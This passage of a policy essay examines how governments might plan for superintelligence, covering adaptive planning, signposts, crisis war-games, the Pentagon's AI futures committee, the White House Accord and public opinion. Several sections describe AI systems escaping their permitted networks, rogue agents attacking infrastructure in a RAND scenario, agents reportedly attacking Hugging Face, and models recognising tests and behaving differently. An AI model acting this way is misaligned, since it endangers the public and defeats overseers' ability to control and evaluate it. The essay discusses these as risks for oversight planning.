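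Hayek's argument rules out a plan in which one authority decides which jobs pass to AI, in what order, and what each displaced worker does next. It allows general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted limits on working hours, precautions with poisonous substances and a comprehensive system of social insurance. He also recognised that prices don't reflect some harms, such as factory smoke. The harm from a runaway AI system would be an extreme case, because most of the losses would fall on people who had no dealings with the company that built it.

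In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper compared two kinds of reformer. A utopian engineer designs an ideal society and rebuilds everything all at once to match. Rulers who have staked their authority on the blueprint then tend to silence anyone who complains. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time, so a mistake does limited damage and people can tell what caused it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper added that history depends partly on future discoveries, and nobody can predict the content of a discovery without having already made it.

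This rules out a finished constitution for life after superintelligence and any timetable that treats a forecast of research as settled. It allows unemployment insurance, which Popper himself gave as an example of piecemeal reform, and conditional predictions, such as that tax revenue will fall if wages do. Popper also came to think that the two methods differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises, so even a large reform can be piecemeal if its designers expect to correct it.

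The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials could not follow the textbook method of ranking all their goals and comparing every option. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he wrote that they instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try the most promising, and adjust it. They can also agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose. In one of his examples, liberals in Congress supported more old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare system, while conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. No-regret measures attract support from both sides of the argument about superintelligence in the same way.

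Lindblom's argument counts against a master plan that must be complete before anyone acts. It does not require slow change, and he later argued that small steps in quick succession can transform a policy sooner than rare large ones. He admitted that small steps may never lead to some excellent policies. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that muddling through works only if existing policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Superintelligence would break the second condition, because it would change the problems and the means at the same time.

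In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) applies this tradition to AI. She borrows a contrast from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between dynamism, which favours constant creation, discovery and competition, and stasis, which favours a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner finds a tendency towards stasis in several AI safety ideas, including nonproliferation, the 2023 push to license the training of frontier models, and the assumption that fewer leading projects would be safer. Her most extreme example is a paper by Bostrom, which suggests that stopping some inventions that could destroy civilisation would take real-time surveillance of the whole world. She also distrusts asking for a "theory of victory", because it fixes attention on a single end state.

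Postrel's rules for a dynamic society would let people act on their own knowledge, make commitments that others can enforce, and criticise freely. Toner thinks that transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits fit these rules well. She thinks open models do too, although she wants some caution before developers release the most advanced ones. She also favours building defensive technology, though she can't easily match it to any of the rules. By this standard, Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside laboratories is easy to accept, but his proposal to let regulators block a model is harder. Toner does not think that criticising the remedies removes the dangers. A world in which AI had killed or disempowered people would not be dynamic, however inventive its machines were. She says she doesn't really have solutions.

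Hayek, Popper, Lindblom and Postrel all give good reasons to avoid detailed blueprints, but their arguments rely on people noticing errors and surviving them. A firm that misjudges the market for tin goes bankrupt and others learn from it, but nobody would learn from an AI system that took permanent control at the first attempt. The objection that planners know too little is therefore strongest against plans for jobs, incomes and the distant future (where cluelessness about long-run effects is another reason to avoid detailed plans) and weakest against precautions to prevent a mistake that nobody could undo.

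### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until more is known also has a drawback. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society could change it easily but doesn't know which changes are needed. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

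Leaded petrol shows how long this can last. Companies began selling it in 1923, and within two years public health scientists had warned that the exhaust might poison people, but they couldn't prove it. By the time much better evidence arrived, refineries and car engines depended on lead. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

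A legislature could easily ban AI from deciding benefit claims before any agency had bought a system to do it, but it would have little evidence that the ban was needed. Ten years later it might have plenty of evidence, but no officials left who knew how to decide claims themselves.

The dilemma does not always hold. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although industry already used them widely, and rich countries had stopped making most of them within about a decade. Substitutes made this possible. One way to keep late correction practical for AI is to preserve substitutes for it, such as trained staff, paper procedures and older software. Collingridge similarly advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer choices whose errors can be detected quickly, that do little harm if they turn out badly, and that leave other options open.

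### How an adaptive plan works

Adaptive planning turns this advice into a procedure. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed an early version for the US Army called assumption-based planning. They asked planners to find the assumptions that a plan could not do without, and to watch for signs that one of them was failing. A government could apply the method to superintelligence in six steps:

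1. State the assumptions. A plan might assume that frontier models need huge data centres, or that laboratories report accidents promptly.
2. Choose measures that work across several scenarios, including one in which AI stops improving.
3. Name signposts that would show which scenario is coming true.
4. Attach an action to each signpost and give someone the authority to carry it out.
5. Rehearse the actions with the people who would have to take them.
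6. Revise the plan on fixed dates, and whenever an assumption fails.

The scenarios need to differ enough to expose a weak measure. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a "Plateau" in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Trained inspectors would be useful both there and in a world of rapid progress, but a standby income for most of the workforce would not be useful in a Plateau. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to American security. It recommends that the United States prioritise measures that avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and that keep the country's later options open, rather than try to win a race or restrict the pace of progress.

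London already has a plan of this kind for floods. Britain's Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 without committing to a single forecast of sea level. The agency monitors ten indicators and can choose among several later works, including a new barrier. In 2023 it moved the date for raising the river defences upstream of the present barrier from 2065 to 2050. This approach suits the Thames because the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year and engineers agree on how to measure it. AI changes faster and there is no agreed way to measure its progress, so planners must choose their indicators more carefully.

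The table gives five signposts that an American government might use. The thresholds are invented, and Congress would have to pass laws to authorise some of the actions.

| Signpost | Measurement and threshold | Owner | Action | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerates AI research | Outside examiners twice find a laboratory's test scores growing at three times their earlier rate | Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Evaluators enter the laboratory within 14 days, and the department reviews its waiting period | The result depends on which tests the examiners choose |
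| An AI system escapes | One confirmed case in which a developer takes more than 24 hours to stop a system acting outside its permitted network | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The developer cuts the model's outside access, and the agency warns other laboratories | Human hackers did it |
| Defenders have less time | Open models match restricted ones on a fixed hacking test within three months | National cyber director | Hospitals and utilities switch to emergency repair schedules | Someone trained an open model on the test |
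| Agencies depend on AI | More than 10% of essential agencies cannot work for a week without their main AI system | Government Accountability Office | Those agencies stop automating until they have retrained enough staff | An agency was short of staff for other reasons |
| Progress stalls | The length of task that leading models can complete fails to double in two years | Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The government cuts spending that is useful only if superintelligence arrives | The tests are too easy, or laboratories are holding back their best models |

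The last signpost matters because a plan that can only grow is not really adaptive. Governments rarely close an agency when the danger it was set up for recedes. Sceptics also have more reason to support preparation if the plan specifies in advance when it would shrink. A government could add economic signposts, such as the unemployment trigger for benefits.

False alarms are almost certain. Five signposts checked four times a year make 200 checks in a decade. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the government should expect about four. It can tolerate these if the first response is cheap, like sending in evaluators. For an expensive response, it could require two signposts to raise alarms in the same quarter. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false double alarm in ten years would be about one in seven.

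The stricter rule misses more warnings. Suppose a real intelligence explosion has begun and each of the five signposts independently has a 50% chance of registering it in a given quarter. There is a 97% chance that at least one will register it, but only an 81% chance that at least two will. A reasonable compromise is to investigate and prepare the expensive action after one signpost registers, but wait for a second before carrying it out.

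### What rehearsals have found

Girven, who works on RAND's rehearsals of AGI crises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The standard exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people take part, often playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again.

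*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

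In every run, the players argued about who was responsible, because an attack by China and one by a rogue AI called for incompatible responses. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They therefore looked for steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively once the agents had spread that far. They wanted a ready plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, and said that the United States had not yet done the thinking needed to write one.

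Other scenarios exposed a similar lack of information. In one, which RAND ran six times, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have already reached it. Girven reports that players needed a credible way to check such claims and a framework for working with the laboratories. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

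The AI Futures Project has run its own game more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, after an American company has built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks occur in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. In some, governments hardly react and the leading company takes over their power.

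A third series, Intelligence Rising, included 43 games over four years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran them and reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to limiting catastrophic risks. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office also held a day-long scenario exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian policy institute. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately, although it calls its findings preliminary.

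None of this is good evidence about how likely a crisis is or how it would end, because the games' designers decide much of that beforehand. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's game. The organisers had set the pace of progress in advance to match the forecast in *AI 2027*, and he rolled dice to learn what the AI valued. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did. The game and the forecast are also not independent, since more than a dozen earlier exercises informed *AI 2027*. If 30 games begin from the same assumption about the pace of progress and most reach superintelligence, the results are little evidence about whether the assumption is true.

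RAND's exercises have different weaknesses. Most of the players already worked on AI or national security, and no careers or lives were at stake. In one of the four cyberattack runs, only one of the twelve players was an official. RAND's analysts adjusted the scenario between runs and later judged from written notes which issues had mattered most. RAND's donors include several funders concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

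The games are more informative about what governments lack. Officials know their own agencies, so when they search for a plan and cannot find one, that is some evidence that none exists. A real event also supports the finding about responsibility. In the scenario, investigators need a week to identify the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably behind it.

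Better rehearsals could test whether a plan helps. An organiser could give an adaptive plan to a randomly chosen half of the groups and no plan to the rest, then ask judges who don't know which groups had the plan to grade every group's decisions. Governments that can't afford this could use scenario scrutiny, the story-writing test that the AI Futures Project recommends in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025).

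### The Pentagon's steering committee

US law requires the military to plan for AGI. Senator Mike Rounds first proposed the committee responsible, as the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in a bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and included it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

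The provision, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must forecast over several time horizons which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. Its strategy must also cover how people can override AI and what money, staff and equipment the Pentagon will need.

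The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's legal authority expires on 31 December 2027.

There is little public evidence yet of what the committee has done. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and a member of the committee by law, gave Congress a long account of military AI six weeks after the deadline for setting up the committee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes a targeting system with more than 50,000 users and a chatbot platform with 1.2 million, but does not mention the committee or AGI. The hearing was about current technology, so the omission doesn't show that the Pentagon missed the deadline.

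The law is a half-finished adaptive plan. It requires forecasts, regular meetings and a public report, which is more than most governments have required. But it doesn't define AGI, and it doesn't require the committee to name signposts or say what the Pentagon would do if one appeared. The named members all work for the Pentagon, although much of the relevant knowledge is in private laboratories, as players in RAND's exercises noticed. The committee also expires eleven months after its first report is due, which leaves little time to find out whether its forecasts were accurate.

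Congress could fix most of this with a short amendment to the annual defence authorisation act, extending the committee's term and requiring it to publish measurable signposts. According to LawAI, the drafts for fiscal 2027 already contain provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI. Readers of the January report can check whether it commits the Pentagon to any action that depends on a future measurement.

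### How adaptive plans fail

Governments may ignore their own signposts. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. Ministers had acted on only some of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Britain's pandemic plan also assumed the disease would be influenza, which illustrates why the first step is to write assumptions down where others can challenge them.

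Officials may fail to enforce even a clear threshold. European Union rules required governments to keep annual budget deficits below 3% of national income, but when France and Germany broke the limit, EU finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in November 2003. An AI agency could face the same pressure if the first laboratory to cross a threshold were also the country's most valuable company. Legislators could make the planned response start automatically and let a named official cancel it only by publishing the reasons within a fixed time. Inaction would then no longer block the response, though the official could still cancel one that was necessary.

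People also learn to satisfy a measurement without doing what it was meant to encourage. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. A laboratory might similarly train a model on a published test or classify its research so that the figures stay below a threshold. Capability thresholds for training and release have the same weakness. An AI model may also recognise a test itself and behave differently. Examiners can make gaming harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and inspecting how laboratories use their models in daily work, but each of these makes results harder to compare from one year to the next.

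The third failure is harder to avoid. Somebody has to take a measurement, review it and put the planned action into effect. If these steps take *D* months in total and a capability doubles every *T* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) before the action takes effect.

| Delay before action takes effect | Growth if capability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
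|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

By recent estimates, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 from one quarterly meeting of the Pentagon's committee to the next, and by a factor of about ten between the day the law passed and the day the report is due.

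Planners can allow for a delay by setting the threshold lower. Suppose a government wants new controls in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month's work. If the controls take twelve months to put in place and task length doubles every four months, the government must start when models reach 20 hours. If the doubling time then falls to two months, models will reach 160 hours in only six months, six months before the controls are ready. A threshold of 2.5 hours would have left enough time, but the government would have had to start long before most people saw any reason to.

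Shortening the delay is usually better. Legislators can pass the emergency powers beforehand, laboratories can report measurements continuously, and the officials responsible can practise until the response takes days. This works as long as the doubling time stays roughly constant. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and eventually no committee could meet often enough to keep up. An adaptive plan for that case needs at least one action that slows development itself, and somebody has to take that action while there is still time for a review.

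## Deciding who plans and checking what planning itself causes

An official with the power to slow AI development would be deciding for many people who never gave them the job. Planning can also change the events it prepares for. Critics argue that it makes superintelligence seem inevitable, provokes the race that planners warn about, lets a small group choose everyone's future, and allows companies to write their own rules. These objections would apply even if the forecasts were right.

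### Making superintelligence seem inevitable

People who think a technology is certain to arrive have little reason to ask whether anyone should build it. Engineers may join a laboratory, and investors may fund it, because they think someone else would if they didn't. A government that spends its money on adapting to the technology may stop looking for ways to refuse it.

The history of the AI companies partly supports this objection. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Amodei says he expected several groups to be able to build powerful AI, and hoped that a careful company, Anthropic, would push the others to adopt safer habits. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice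 drew them to Anthropic. But he admits that a company sets a stronger example when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Altman's remark is one founder's opinion, and cheaper computing might eventually have tempted somebody anyway. Still, resignation seems common in the industry. Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, described a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's coming test "inevitable", but he also calls belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. If belief in doom can be self-fulfilling, the belief that superintelligence must arrive could be too.

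The best reply is that taking a technology seriously can also help to stop it. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned cloning human babies, although nobody had cloned one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also denies that the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation can change where that is.

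Under the invented figures for full preparation, if the chance of superintelligence is 30%, full preparation has a lower expected loss than no-regret measures alone unless preparing raises that chance above about 46%. If the chance is 22%, close to the break-even point, a rise of about three percentage points would cancel the advantage. The objection therefore matters most to a government that was already undecided.

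Planners can check for this effect by comparing successive editions of the plan. If the wording changes from "if" to "when" without new evidence, or funding for inspection and pacing shrinks while funding for adaptation grows, they have probably stopped treating superintelligence as a choice. Subsidies for new data centres, justified as preparation, would be an even clearer warning.

### Talking a race into existence

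In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it can make countries more fearful and cooperation harder. If a race does follow, it rewards developers who neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could start one.

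Whether talk can do this depends on what each side wants. In the earlier game without sabotage, each state gained by racing, whatever the other did, so a speech could not have changed its choice. Now suppose both states fear losing control of a superintelligence built in a hurry. Each gets 0 if both hold back and −5 if both race. If only one races, it gets −3 and the other gets −20. If state A thinks B will race with probability *b*, A's expected payoff is −20*b* from holding back and −3 − 2*b* from racing. A should hold back only if *b* is below one in six, or about 17%. A speech that raised A's estimate from 10% to 20% would therefore lead A to race, even if B had never planned to.

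Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The armed forces and their suppliers had their own reasons to want more missiles, so the mistaken belief in a "missile gap" was not the only cause.

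American leaders now talk about AI in similar terms. Trump told technology executives in September, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about a Chinese race are also harder to sustain than they were in 2025. HotAir (2026), a conservative site hostile to Amodei, reports that 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions posted a road map to recursive self-improvement two days before Amodei's September essay. The road map is a research paper rather than a state programme, but the essay cannot have provoked it.

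Defenders of strategic planning can fairly answer that the race has causes other than talk. American laboratories compete with one another for customers and staff, and would do so even if nobody mentioned China. A government that ignored a rival's real progress would also plan badly. Governments can reduce the danger that planning will intensify the race by separating descriptions of what a rival has built from guesses about its intentions.

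Officials could check whether rhetoric is driving policy by recording the evidence behind every claim about a rival, such as the rival's chip purchases, budgets and orders to laboratories. If their own programme keeps growing while that evidence stays the same, they are probably reacting to their own rhetoric. They should also worry if foreign officials begin quoting the home government's strategy papers to justify larger budgets.

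### A few people choosing for everyone

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field, the study of existential risk. They argued that its most influential approach, the "techno-utopian approach", relied on a moral outlook that few people share. This approach combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that more happy lives are always better, and the belief that the far future matters most. When researchers build those values into the definition of a catastrophe, ministers can mistake a political choice for a technical finding. Cremer and Kemp also feared that governments would use talk of catastrophe to justify dangerous emergency measures.

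MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale for grand challenges illustrates the problem. Its upper end is moral perfection, so a society that wanted to stay as it is would score poorly. Cremer and Kemp propose studying what could kill people separately from which future is best, bringing more kinds of people into the field, and making its policy advice more democratic.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose ideas Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these ideas made AGI an unquestioned goal, and that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability while power becomes more concentrated. They also object that nobody can properly test a system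 with no defined purpose, and want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

The history is the weaker part of their case, because an idea can have ugly origins and still be correct. Their point about testing does not depend on the history, and a government could accept that point by favouring specialised systems. Planning also does not require the philosophy that all four critics attack. Jones, for example, argues for heavy spending while counting only people alive today. Abandoning planning would not widen the group that decides, because the companies would continue to choose.

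Planners can test their advice by changing the values behind it. If they would still recommend a measure to someone who cares only about people alive now and has no wish to settle space, the recommendation doesn't depend on a narrow philosophy. If they wouldn't, they should tell voters which value supports it. Planners could also publish what outsiders asked for and what they changed as a result, because if public consultation never changes anything, the same few people are probably still deciding.

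### Companies writing the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Critics of Amodei's essays use the term for two fears. One is that strict rules will keep out Anthropic's rivals. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made this charge in October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By August 2026 he was warning of a "DMV for AI", in which models would wait for approval like drivers at an American licensing office. Le Pogam similarly predicted that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, as Freedom Bunker reported after the November essay.

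Fixed costs make this possible. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Regulators could exempt small developers, and Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier. That protects most start-ups, but not one about to reach the frontier.

The other fear is that companies will accept rules too weak to restrain them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the November essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), that bill, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. If that account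 is right, it supports Bullock's fear more than Sacks's, because a regulator that rarely blocks models cannot hold up many rivals. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project add that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could officially endorse risky work.

Evaluators inside a company could come under its influence too. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who worked alongside its employees for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator on equal pay might depend on the company's own backers for the money. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before both collapsed. Karpf was writing about the September plan, which relied on voluntary commitments.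 The November principles would make evaluators compulsory and allow them to come from the government. This meets part of his criticism but doesn't settle who would pay them or how much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. His best defence is that a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good. A company that already meets a standard also shows that others could meet it.

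Bullock proposes a fair test, in which Congress writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such laws one of his priorities and to leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections. American lobbyists file reports every quarter, so anyone can compare that promise with Anthropic's lobbying spending. Regulators could also publish how many evaluators later take jobs at the companies they examined, and how often an evaluator's finding delayed a model.

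### Three sources of authority

Companies can promise to restrain themselves, a legislature can compel them to, or a government can ask ordinary citizens what restraint they want, for example through a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose the assembly's members by lottery to resemble the population. The members hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations.

| | White House Accord | Legislation in the new Congress | Citizens' assembly |
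|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each company, within four broad commitments | Congress and the president, or two thirds of both houses without him | Members recommend, and a government or the voters decide |
| Who checks | The company's own team and board committee, and an auditor it hires | A federal agency, licensed evaluators or the courts, depending on the bill | Usually the press and legislators, who can ask what the government did with the advice |
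| What happens on breach | No stated penalty | Fines, shutdown orders, damages or prison, depending on the bill | Nothing, unless the government bound itself in advance |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor check whether the monitoring works, and an independent board committee oversees both.

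Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Microsoft trains large models, so the accord does not cover every important American developer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that fails to comply. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might still face action for misleading customers or investors.

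The commitments became easier to check on 3 December, when the administration and the companies set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that date. An auditor hired at the end of December would have only a month to examine a company before the review, so a favourable result would be weak evidence of compliance.

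The accord could still prepare the way for a law. It says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Auditors who start work now would at least show legislators which checks are practical.

### What the new Congress could pass

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding Trump's veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks getting the votes to end debate is probably achievable, but that overriding a veto would be very difficult unless the sponsors weakened the bill until it did little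 good.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the veto as an advantage. He expects it to favour light regulation that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. The two agree about the obstacle but disagree about whether a law that could get past it would be enough.

The bills also give power to different people. The bipartisan Frontier Act relies on the commerce secretary. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump appoints both secretaries, so those powers might go unused while he opposes regulation. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and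 operators of AI agents liable in court for hacking. Courts can award damages without the president's approval, but they usually act only after the harm.

Despite a veto threat, Congress can attach measures to the annual defence bill, question nominees for government posts and call company executives to testify. Representative Casar wants executives to testify under oath, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Hearings could establish which safety tests companies have kept secret, though they cannot stop a training run. AP reported on 4 December that legislators still disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. That question matters more if the federal law is weak.

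Wiblin guesses that a strong law will pass only after another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He expects the debate afterwards to be angrier and to involve many legislators who know little about AI, so he wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. This partly addresses Cremer and Kemp's fear of emergency measures, because calm drafters are more likely to include limits, appeals and an expiry date. Early drafting would not address that fear if a small group wrote the draft in private and presented it to Congress during a panic.

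### What the public wants

Large majorities of Americans want slower AI development and stricter rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll on speed, and CBS News asked whether to slow or stop AI (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The details of the Reuters/Ipsos sample come from United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
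|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI | Slow it, with very few in favour of stopping completely |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | In favour: 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters |

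A large majority of Americans would also require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate it. Such experts can advise or audit, but they could punish a company only if a legislature gave them the power.

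Neither party can claim much of a mandate from the AP-NORC poll, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The difference between the parties is smaller than the poll's 2.9-point margin of error.

Wording changes poll results a good deal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. But in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, only 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely could agree with the first statement and reject the second.

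People answering polls also don't have to choose between wishes that may conflict. Most respondents in the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down, but they also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both may be possible if China slows too, but a government can't learn from the poll which to give up if China refuses. "More regulation" could mean a label on a chatbot or a ban on superintelligence. Polls also can't establish whether a 90-day wait would make AI safer, and Americans can't consent on behalf of people in other countries.

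### Citizens' assemblies on AI

An assembly has time to consider the choices that polls leave out. Belgium held one in early 2024, when 60 randomly chosen people met for three weekends to discuss how the European Union should handle AI. It covered AI in general, so it is only a small precedent for a decision about superintelligence.

Assemblies on other subjects show that a link to political decision-making matters more than the quality of the discussion. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and two thirds of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them, and the members had no way to hold him to his promise.

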